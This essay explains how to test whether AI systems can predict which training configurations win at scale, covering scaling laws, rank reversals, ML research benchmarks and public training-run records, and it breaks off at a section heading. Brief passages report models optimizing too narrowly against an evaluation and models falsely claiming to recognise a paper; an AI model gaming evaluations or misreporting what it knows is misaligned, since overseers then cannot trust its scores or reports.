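# Testing whether AI systems can predict which training configurations win at scale

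## What a scaling decision is and how judgment about one can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. Its developers have to fix the design before they train it, and at the largest sizes they usually get one attempt, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). So they first train a few small models with, for example, different datasets or different optimizers (the procedures that adjust the network after each batch of text), then train the large model with whichever choice worked best. A scaling decision is the choice of which configuration to train at a scale where the developer can afford only one or a few runs. A configuration is the full set of choices that define a training run: data, architecture, optimizer, model size, amount of text, and hyperparameters, which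 are settings such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is).

AI agents already do much of the small-scale work. However, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which looked at agents inside four frontier laboratories and found no evidence that any of the four relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Testing an AI system's judgment by letting it allocate a large budget is expensive, because each test requires a large training run. It is cheaper to have the system predict the outcomes of finished runs, which are already paid for and have recorded results.

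### Size, loss and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is their count. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens in a training run. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3.00 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20 (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 2.19 nats means about 1 in 9. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on.

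Users care more about downstream accuracy, the share of correct answers on a benchmark such as a multiple-choice exam. This measure is hard to use in small experiments, because a small model may do no better than guessing on a test that clearly distinguishes large models from one another.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate is

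C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The figure of six operations per parameter per token goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Erben, Negele and colleagues explain it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025). Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, N includes only the active parameters. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

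A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint at 10 billion tokens of a longer run has a higher loss than a finished 10-billion-token run. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with the 2020 work to this difference. The 2020 work advised that a tenfold increase in compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length and found that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The ranking of configurations can also change late in a run. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate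 was falling.

### Proxy runs and target runs

A proxy run is a small, inexpensive training run that developers use to learn about a larger one, called the target run. The proxy is useful only if an improvement at its scale predicts an improvement at the target's scale, which is how *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) frames the problem.

The classic case comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who asked whether the compute used to train Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, would have been better spent on a smaller model trained on more text. They trained over 400 proxy models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the best model for Gopher's budget would be about four times smaller. One of their three analyses used budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while they put Gopher's at 5.76 × 10²³, so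 that analysis extrapolated to about 190 times its largest budget. They then tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla at Gopher's compute budget, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of benchmarks and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

What carried them over that gap was a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. The simplest version uses compute alone:

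L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the corresponding term in their own formula as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The fitted floor presumably also includes loss from any mismatch between the training data and the test text, so two configurations trained on different data can have different floors on the same test text. A is the removable loss at C = 1, and α sets how fast compute reduces it. With α = 0.2, ten times the compute leaves 63% of the removable loss.

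### When the small winner loses

In a made-up example with two configurations, C is compute in units of the proxy budget, so the proxy run has C = 1 and the target run has C = 1,000. Configuration A's loss follows L = 2.00 + 1.00·C^(−0.2), and configuration B's follows L = 1.90 + 1.15·C^(−0.2). B has more loss that added compute can remove, and a lower loss floor.

| Compute C | Loss of configuration A | Loss of configuration B | B minus A |
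|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.51 | 4.79 | +0.277 |
| 0.1 | 3.58 | 3.72 | +0.138 |
| 1 (proxy) | 3.00 | 3.05 | +0.050 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 2.63 | −0.005 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.36 | −0.040 |
| 1,000 (target) | 2.25 | 2.19 | −0.062 |

Configuration A wins at the proxy scale, but the curves cross where 0.15·C^(−0.2) equals 0.10, near C = 7.6, and configuration B leads by 0.06 nats at the target scale. This is a rank reversal, meaning a pair of configurations whose order at small scale is the opposite of their order at the target scale. Someone who trusted the proxy and chose A would need about 4,200 proxy budgets to reach the loss that B reaches with 1,000.

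The change in the gap with scale could have suggested that configuration B would overtake configuration A. A pair of runs at C = 0.1 and another at C = 0.01 together use only 0.22 proxy budgets. Combined with the proxy result, they show B's deficit shrinking from 0.277 at C = 0.01 to 0.138 at C = 0.1 and 0.050 at C = 1. The second reduction is smaller than the first by a factor of 1.58, and if that pattern holds, the gap falls just below zero at C = 10. Ten more pairs at C = 1 would not have helped, because they would only have increased confidence that A is better at that scale.

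Real measurements include seed noise, the variation between runs that differ only in random initialization and data order. If noise moves the gap at C = 1 from 0.05 to 0.07, the same extrapolation leaves configuration A ahead by about 0.01 at the target, and the developer picks the wrong configuration despite following the procedure correctly. A pair of runs at C = 100 would be far more convincing and would use a fifth of the target run's compute.

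Some real reversals are much larger. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how many times to repeat a scarce body of text. They took 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical and scientific collection, and mixed in general web text so that the scarce text made up 80% of training. A model with 50 million parameters reached a lower loss with sixteen passes over the scarce text than with eight. With 80 million parameters, eight passes won by 0.104 nat. With 520 million, eight passes won by 0.524 nat, and by 0.509 when the experiment was rerun with six new seeds. A developer who chose sixteen passes based on the smallest model would have trained the largest on twice as many tokens and ended up with a higher loss. The proposed explanation is that more passes help by adding training, but repeating the same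 text can hurt performance on new text, and this harm grows relative to the benefit as models get larger.

Wang and Kanamori also state that the order flips exactly when the configuration that trails at small scale gains more from the increase in size than its rival, and the difference in gains exceeds its initial deficit. In the made-up example, configuration B's loss falls by 0.861 and configuration A's by 0.749, so the difference of 0.112 exceeds B's deficit of 0.05. A more precise small experiment measures the deficit more accurately but leaves the difference in gains unknown.

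Curves from several small sizes did help them. On two other collections, one medical and one legal, they used models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to shortlist three of seven repetition counts before training anything at 520 million. Both shortlists included the count that was best at 520 million, which beat the count that had won at 80 million by 0.854 nat on the medical text and 2.492 on the legal. Predicting a single winner was harder. On Proof-Pile-2, a simple formula fitted to the small runs predicted that four passes would be best for the 520-million model, but eight was better.

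Proxies can also mislead because of how they were trained, so judging a scaling decision well requires checking their training setup as well as their losses. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for the standard optimizer AdamW made training up to twice as fast, enough to account for many of the speedups claimed for rival optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They were still ahead at the larger size, but a developer also has to consider that the smaller advantage gives less reason to switch. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), proxies trained at ordinary learning rates agreed only modestly with large models on how datasets ranked (a rank correlation below 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), and much lower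 learning rates improved the agreement.

### Asking about runs that have already finished

A retrospective prediction task is a question about a finished run whose outcome is hidden from the system being tested. To build one, the examiner needs the run, a record of what someone could have known before it started, and the result for scoring. In the made-up example, the system would get descriptions of both configurations and the losses up to C = 1, and the examiner would withhold the last row of the table.

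Tasks that test this judgment take several forms. In a ranking task, the system predicts which configuration will do best at the target scale. In a forecasting task, it predicts a number, such as the final loss, ideally with a range. In an experiment-selection task, it sees a list of past experiments and the resources each one used. It must spend that amount from its budget to see a result, and it uses the results it has seen to predict larger runs.

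A system can forecast losses poorly and still choose the right configuration. If its predictions are 0.3 nat too low for both configurations, it still picks the winner, whereas errors of only 0.04 nat in opposite directions may lead it to pick the wrong one. Choosing which experiments to run is also difficult. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two candidate scaling laws can agree on every small experiment and diverge at the target scale, so that often only an experiment using much more compute can distinguish them. The benchmark replays recorded results, so an agent can use 10²⁰ FLOP of its experiment budget while the only compute actually consumed is that of running the agent.

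A ranking question requires results for both options, but developers seldom train the losing one at full size. Gopher and Chinchilla are an exception, but they would make a poor question now because the answer is very probably in the training data of any recent language model. Controlled collections such as *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) partly make up for the missing results with comparisons at modest sizes.

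### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Implementing a training method means turning a description into code that runs correctly. An agent can do this for both configurations in the table without any idea which one to scale up.

Improving a small model by trial and error takes more judgment. The agent proposes a change, trains the model, looks at the score and proposes another change. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated this skill from implementation by letting the model under test design the experiments while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), though Jaffe and Sherburn say that one H100 is far below the scale of frontier development. The skill depends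 on feedback. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that most research agents decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate. At C = 1, such an agent would choose configuration A, and a better agent would choose it sooner.

A scaling decision requires predicting what a change will do at a scale one cannot try. Benchmarks mostly don't test this ability because checking the answers requires large runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between describing a component of training, implementing it, and knowing what it does to a run. They showed nine language models two loss curves and two anonymized groups of settings from the same sweep (a group of runs that differ only in one or a few deliberately varied settings) and asked which settings had produced which curve. The five strongest models were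 right more than 80% of the time, and three did no better than chance. But the models were given the finished curves, which a developer choosing a target run doesn't have.

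## What machine learning research benchmarks score, and why choices about scale are mostly left out

Much of the interest in measuring this judgment comes from people who forecast how far AI could automate AI research. In a laboratory where every chip is busy, agents that write code ten times faster mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run, while agents that choose better experiments get more out of the same chips. If 5% of the ideas a laboratory tests are helpful, raising that share to 10% yields as many improvements as doubling the compute would. The most that better selection could gain in this case is a factor of 20, because the share cannot exceed 100%. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of automated AI research, similarly argues that without better experiment selection, limited hardware and the wait for results would bring sharply diminishing returns.

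A poor scaling decision also wastes compute directly, as in the made-up example with configurations A and B. Yet Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and cover little of how researchers generate and prioritize ideas.

### What earns the score

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 benchmarks, including itself, and lists the standard each one uses for scoring. These standards include medals in data-science competitions, published results, grading rubrics, a language model's judgment and the performance of human-designed methods. None of the 20 scores an agent on how well it predicts the outcome of a larger run. The comparison has a column for scalability, but a benchmark can earn a full mark either for tasks that are sensitive to scale or for an evaluation design that scales.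 MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle data-science competitions, gets a full mark.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) makes a similar comparison that includes hardware and time limits. The table below draws on both comparisons and covers six of the best-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What earns the score | Compute for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions | Results good enough for a medal | 24 GB of GPU memory, 24 hours |
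| PostTrainBench | 28 | Improving a small pretrained model | 10 hours |
| nanoGPT speedrun | 1 | Reaching a fixed loss in the shortest time | Eight H100s, for minutes |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | Reproducing the paper, graded on a rubric | 24 GB, 12 hours |
| ResearchGym | 5 papers | Approaching or beating a withheld method | 12 GB, 12 to 24 hours |
| MLS-Bench | 140 | Beating human-designed methods | 5 H100-hours on average |

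An agent could do well on any of them while being wrong about what wins at scale, although the reasons differ.

MLE-bench scores the agent's model at the size the agent trained it. No larger run follows, so the agent's mistaken beliefs about what would work at a larger scale don't affect the score. PostTrainBench has the same limitation. The agent receives a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not been trained further for particular uses, and must improve it on a benchmark such as a mathematics exam. The training recipe that works best on a model with 2 billion parameters may not be the best for one with 200 billion, but the agent gets the same score either way.

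The nanoGPT speedrun comes closer, because it is about pretraining itself. Contestants try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Winning ideas can carry over to larger models. One of the records introduced Muon, an optimizer that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

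But a race to a fixed loss can also favour the wrong configuration. With the formulas from the made-up example and a target loss of 3.00 nats, configuration A needs 1 unit of compute and configuration B needs 1.25. A would win the race but is the wrong choice for a run of 1,000 units. The speedrun's public record also leaves out failed ideas, which a test of judgment needs as well as successful ones.

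In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a published result, so it can read in the paper which method won and doesn't have to choose one. A faithful implementation is enough for full marks.

### Benchmarks that require a new method

Inventing a method takes more judgment than reproducing one. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers from 2025 conferences, on topics such as image retrieval and explaining time series. They removed each paper's own method from its code but left the datasets, the older methods and the scoring scripts. The agent must devise a method that beats the older ones, and its main score is its result divided by that of the withheld method. An agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's own method. The agent's method is tested at the scale of the original experiments, so the score doesn't measure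 whether it would still win with a hundred times the compute.

MLS-Bench does more to address scale. In each task the agent may edit one component of a system, for example the optimizer or the training objective, while Lyu and colleagues freeze the evaluation code and shared settings such as batch size. Where the agent could otherwise win by enlarging the model, they cap the number of parameters. Every task has at least three strong human-designed baselines and at least three settings, which can differ in benchmark, environment or model size. The worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. The final score is a geometric mean over the settings, so a method that fails badly in one of them can't make up for it in the others.

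Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that methods often help at small scale and then fail at large scale. They keep a task at its original size when they have the resources. Otherwise, they shrink it as little as possible and accept the smaller setting only if the existing baselines rank in the same order as in the published results.

This is a sensible rule, and it presumably removes many settings too small to be informative. Passing it is weaker evidence about a new method, which is not among the baselines. Suppose configuration A is the best baseline in the made-up example and beats the other baselines at both C = 1 and C = 1,000, so the setting at C = 1 satisfies the rule. An agent that invents configuration B will score below A there, even though B wins at the larger scale, and an agent that finds a minor improvement to A will score above both. A setting can also pass fairly easily by luck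 when there are few baselines. One that ranked three baselines at random would match the published order one time in six. The published order itself comes from whatever scale the original researchers had the compute to run.

Running all 140 tasks takes 704.7 H100-hours, and a 30-task version takes 99.2. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, the full benchmark uses roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Training Gopher used about 570 times as much compute, and training Llama 3.1 405B used about 37,000 times as much.

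Lyu and colleagues found that agents were noticeably better at tuning than at inventing methods, and were far from reliably beating the human designs. They also tried letting agents allocate compute themselves, but the main score is still based on the finished method. The models that ran the full benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old.

### Agreement with opinion

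A benchmark can test judgment without any training runs if it uses people's opinions as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) does this for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The model being tested has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

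The scores of other researchers agreed with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, narrowly above chance, and the other models did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues also report that before discussion, and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% with discussion and strong confidence, and to 77% when the gap in scores was also larger.

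Researchers' opinions may be the best available answer key for safety proposals, since it is often unclear what result would show that a proposal was good. Scaling decisions have measurable outcomes, and opinions about them can be wrong. Before Chinchilla, a researcher who followed the 2020 scaling advice would have put most of the extra compute into a larger model. A benchmark based on such preferences would have marked an agent down for predicting that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would outperform Gopher.

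Citations are easier to collect than expert opinions and can stand in for them. One test used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as its answer key. It covered 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Models saw the core ideas of two papers at a time and picked one, and these picks produced a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting citation velocity. Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because researchers also cite papers for being early, convenient or written by well-known groups. Benchmarks that label pairs of ideas by their measured results avoid this problem.

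### What OpenAI measures under self-improvement

OpenAI tests its major models for AI self-improvement, one of the risk categories it tracks, and reports the results in system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduced a set of five tests, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used the same set.

KernelGen 1P and MLE-Bench Revised have little to do with choosing training configurations. In the first, the agent writes fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware, and the second consists of 72 machine learning competitions. PostTrainBench Lite is a shorter version of PostTrainBench, with three base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, four target benchmarks and five hours on one H100.

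The NanoGPT test resembles the speedrun. The agent has one H100 and must modify a training script so that a small language model reaches a target score as quickly as possible. The reward is the fraction of the baseline training time saved, and the best human solution saves 72.38%. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't demonstrate an ability to design, derisk and operate pretraining runs at frontier scale. Derisking means checking in advance, usually with smaller runs, whether a large run is likely to work, and it includes most of what goes into a scaling decision.

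The remaining test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's past internal experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours to days to resolve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which is below the level that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability in self-improvement. OpenAI dropped an earlier question set, OPQA, after it turned out to include problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Finding a bug means explaining why an experiment went wrong, usually with the code and logs at hand. An agent could be excellent at this and still not know which of two bug-free configurations to scale up.

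In November OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a High rating for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The model's system card also describes a test that is much closer to a retrospective prediction task, but in biology. According to the description quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the probability that each experiment supported its hypothesis. The design isn't specific to biology, so OpenAI could ask a model the same kind of question about the company's own training runs.

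### Judgment inferred from the final artifact

Existing benchmarks partly measure judgment through the final artifact, because an agent that chooses its experiments well wastes less of its budget. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the coding agent fixed and found that the choice of experiments affected the quality of the final result. Bad decisions can also lower scores, as OpenAI saw on PostTrainBench Lite when models reasoning at high effort sometimes optimized too narrowly against the evaluation.

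The defence fails when an agent can test many ideas. Suppose one agent picks ideas that work 10% of the time and codes fast enough to test 20 of them, while another picks ideas that work 30% of the time but can test only two. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the fast agent has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, and the slow agent has a 51% chance. A benchmark that scores the final artifact will usually rank the fast agent higher. But a developer who can do only one large run should use the slow agent's pick, because it is three times as likely to work.

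An artifact tells us more about an agent's judgment of scale when the examiner tests it at a larger scale than the agent could try. Some MLS-Bench tasks partly do this, since their settings can include several sizes of the underlying model. If the agent can't see the result at the largest size before it submits, it has to predict that result, and the score then partly reflects its judgment about scale. But the score also depends on coding and tuning, and the largest size has to fit into an average of 5 H100-hours per task.

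### Why benchmarks leave the choice out

The obvious explanation for leaving out choices about scale is the compute that large training runs take, but this only rules out tests in which the training happens after the agent has answered. At the throughput assumed above, a run with Gopher's compute takes about 400,000 H100-hours, so a test with 100 questions and two such runs per question would take 80 million. Nobody is going to repeat that for every new model. But an examiner who asks about finished runs can use the same results to test one system after another, as long as the answers stay hidden.

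Artifacts are also easy to grade, and this has influenced which tasks exist. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 conference papers. They removed those without public code and data and those that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory, which left 90, and then picked five by hand, partly because they could be graded objectively. Such a memory limit excludes large training runs. The researchers describe reliable grading as the main bottleneck in adding new tasks. However, a prediction about a finished run is even easier to grade, because the examiner only has to compare it with a recorded number. Ease of grading therefore explains why benchmark designers prefer artifacts to research proposals, but not why they would prefer artifacts to predictions.

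Public models also differ in many ways at once. If one released model beats another and they differ in data, architecture and size, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. This is a serious problem for explaining results but a smaller one for predicting them. Researchers can still check which of two configurations reached the lower loss, however many choices differ, as long as both losses were measured in the same way. But predicting the winner may be too easy, because the run with more compute will usually win, and a system would score very well by always picking it.

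The lack of counterfactual runs is a harder problem. Pairs like Gopher and Chinchilla are rare at frontier scale, so usually nobody knows whether the choice was right. The existing runs are also a biased sample, because somebody already thought they were the best option. The lack of counterfactuals affects forecasting tasks less, since a question about a run's final loss can be scored from that run alone.

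Finally, a few companies hold the most relevant records and keep them private. Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity could justify showing some measures of research automation only to auditors or key government officials. A list of which configurations won at large scale would presumably be more sensitive than most such measures, because it would give competitors the results of very expensive experiments. This explains why outsiders haven't built the test from frontier runs. It is a weaker explanation for the laboratories, which could publish a score without releasing the records, as OpenAI did with its 41 internal bugs. Laboratories may already be testing their models on past scaling decisions in private. Outside researchers can use only the runs that developers have published in enough detail.

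## Choosing past runs and hiding their outcomes

Developers publish many finished models but few usable records of how they trained them. Zhao and colleagues gathered 17,805 records of public training runs to teach a small model to forecast, but only 3,024 passed their checks for eligibility, overlap with the test questions and clean curves. Questions about scaling decisions demand even more, because each needs at least two runs that an examiner can fairly compare.

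### What a usable record contains

Ideally, the runs differ in one factor at a time. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected losses and benchmark results for 485 published models. A collection like this works well for studying how loss falls with size, but it is a poor source of ranking questions, because the models differ in many choices at once and a system could often pick the better one by comparing compute alone.

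The losing option also has to be trained to completion, because the ranking can still change late in training. Magnusson and colleagues did this in DataDecide for every dataset option at the largest size.

Each option needs sensible hyperparameters at every size, or the comparison may mostly measure a badly chosen learning rate. Even small changes in learning rate can matter. In a small test model described in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), the largest spike in one component's gradient (the adjustment that training computes for it) was about 6 times the median. Raising that component's learning rate by 20% produced a spike about 60 times the median. If two options tolerate different learning rates, using the same rate for both can determine which one wins.

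Repeating runs with different seeds shows which differences are large enough to ask about. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds, even at their largest model size. In a sweep of small models by Zhao and colleagues, the final losses of runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. If two single runs in that sweep had losses 0.005 nats apart, their order could easily reverse with new seeds, so asking which had the lower loss would be a bad question.

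The logs should contain the settings at launch, the code, the data and frequent measurements. Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasters on runs that individuals and small teams had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These runs had a median of 7 logged points for every 2% of training, compared with 59 in the curated runs, and every forecasting method did much worse on them. Part of this gap comes from the data rather than the forecasters' judgment, since even the best smooth curve, fitted in hindsight, described the uploaded runs less well. The researchers reproduced 95% of that difference in fit by thinning the curated logs and adding noise.

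Finally, the record needs a wide span of sizes, so that the examiner can show the small runs and withhold a much larger one.

### Pythia, OLMo and Marin

Much of the material that outsiders can use comes from three open projects. Biderman and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 to let others study how language models develop during training. OLMo is a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024.

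| Source | Parameters | Tokens per run | Checkpoints | What varies | Seeds | Questions it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per run | Size; duplicates kept or removed | 1 | Many curve forecasts, one decision |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | 154 per run | Seed | 10 | How much noise to expect |
| OLMo to OLMo 3 | 1 to 32 billion | 2 to 6 trillion | Hundreds per run | Nearly everything, between generations | Mostly 1 | Forecasts of long curves |
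| Marin's Delphi suite | Up to 25 billion | Up to 628 billion | Yes | Size and tokens | Several at the three largest budgets | Forecasting large runs from small ones |
| Marin's sweeps | Mostly small | Differs by sweep | Differs by sweep | Data mixture, repetition, optimizer and more | Differs by sweep | Many decisions at small scale |
| Marin's largest runs | 8 to 535 billion | 1 to 18 trillion | Yes | Nearly everything, sometimes during the run | 1 | Forecasts registered in advance |

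Pythia has models of eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile, a large text collection, and once on the same collection without its duplicate documents. If an examiner asks for the loss at eight later points on each loss curve, as Zhao and colleagues do, the 16 runs yield 128 forecasting targets. The examiner can also withhold the 12-billion-parameter model and ask for its loss given the seven smaller ones. This forecast is difficult because all the models were trained on the same amount of text. The smallest got about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so the forecast has to account for a change in that ratio as well as in size.

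Pythia varies only one decision, whether to remove duplicates from the training data. An examiner can ask about it at all eight sizes, but a system that guessed once and repeated its guess might get every question right. Biderman and colleagues also found no clear benefit from removing duplicates, so neither choice is a clear winner. DataDecide has 25 datasets, which give 300 different pairs to ask about at the largest size alone.

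*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, but no new configurations. Comparing these runs shows how much results can differ when only the seed changes. An examiner could also use them as trick questions. The ten seeds make 45 pairs at each size, or 225 in total, and nobody can know in advance which run in a pair will do better. If a system repeatedly picks a winner with 90% confidence, it is overconfident, and the examiner should trust its confidence less on real decisions too.

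The OLMo models are much closer to current practice. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, comes in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. But the institute changed the data, architecture and training schedule together between generations, and it didn't train a second 32-billion-parameter model with the choices it had rejected. The smaller experiments around these releases are a better source of decisions for the test. Zhao and colleagues took 25 of their test runs from the public logs of OLMoE, the institute's mixture-of-experts model.

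Marin comes closest to having everything the test needs, though no single part of the project has it all. The project logs the hyperparameters, code versions, datasets, metrics and artifacts of its experiments, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with links to their logs and often a one-line conclusion, which for several is that the change made little difference. For example, adding reformatted Wikipedia pages, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts late in training brought no major improvement. With such cases in the test, a system can't score well by predicting that every new idea helps.

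Most of Marin's decisions are in its sweeps. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with matched compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes just over 1,000 small runs with different data mixtures, which Marin has released as a dataset. *Pre-training under infinite compute* comes with the logs of about 2,000 runs that vary the model's size, how often it repeats its data, and other settings. The researchers had already built their intuitions in many smaller runs outside these logs, so ideas that failed early are probably underrepresented.

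Delphi is the best part of Marin for forecasting across sizes. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite inspired by Pythia, with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, a range of about 33,000 to 1. All of its runs follow one recipe, so it offers even fewer decisions than Pythia. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* partly makes up for this by sweeping the learning rate and data mix of an additional training phase. It fits its formulas only to the smaller runs and checks the predictions against the runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, so it has almost exactly the structure a retrospective prediction task needs.

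Marin's largest runs are poor material for comparisons. In its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin says it started the run, took many measurements and made changes along the way. The loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team changed the architecture to rescue the run. There is no second run without the change to compare it with.

### Where the answers leak

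These records are usable because they are public, but so are their outcomes. Pythia's results have been online since 2023, and the training data of most current language models probably includes them, along with many papers that analyse them.

It is hard to find out what a model remembers. In 2026, a researcher showed models the headline finding of each of four AI safety papers and asked them to guess the remaining experiments. The researcher checked for memorization by asking each model whether it recognized the paper, and reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had memorized *Alignment Pretraining*. A critic pointed out that this paper was published in December 2025, two months after the release of Haiku 4.5, and that Sonnet 4.6's knowledge ended in May 2025. Both models had presumably answered yes about a paper that was not in their training data.

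The researcher then gave the models only a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. No model could name any of *Alignment Pretraining*'s six authors, but three models named four of the five people who wrote a paper from April 2026. Those people had worked together on a well-known paper in early 2025, so the models could have guessed their names. The critic suggested asking for as many details of a paper's content as possible and comparing the answers with those of a model too old to have seen the paper. Both the researcher and the critic concluded that memorization probably hadn't affected the results.

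This last check also works for training runs. The examiner names a run and asks a newer and an older model for its final loss, without showing either one the loss curve. If the newer model is far more accurate, it may have memorized the result, or it may just be better at guessing. The check therefore works best when the answer has several digits that nobody could infer.

An agent with web access can look up the outcomes of past runs even if it doesn't remember them. Marin's list of experiments includes conclusions, such as that the Llama 3 tokenizer is the best, and Open Athena offers a command-line tool for asking questions about Marin's records. When Zhao and colleagues let agents search the web, they filtered out the project that each run came from. Even a careful filter can miss copies. For example, a company that hosts models has its own copy of Delphi's description, which includes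 the accuracy of the forecast for the largest run.

Names can also reveal which run won. DataDecide's table of datasets describes DCLM-Baseline as state of the art and C4 as a filtered web crawl from April 2019, so a system could pick the winner by reputation. Removing the names may matter less if the system can see part of the curve. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the names of base models, datasets and algorithms from the Hugging Face runs, the forecasting error of three strong models changed by at most 4%. But these models had seen the first fifth of each run, which already shows roughly where the loss is. In a ranking task without any curves, a system could be relying mostly on famous names.

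Some settings reveal what happened later in the run. For the same Hugging Face runs, Zhao and colleagues computed the learning-rate schedule from the complete log and showed it to the forecasters as part of the configuration. A log cut off at 20% would have given a different schedule label in 118 of 232 runs. They also calculated the planned number of steps for 17 reinforcement learning runs from complete logs. The final configuration of the 32-billion-parameter Marin run includes a component that the team added after the loss became unstable, so a system asked whether the run would stay stable could infer the answer from the configuration. The examiner should therefore show the settings as they stood at launch.

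### Sibling runs and the NCPL result

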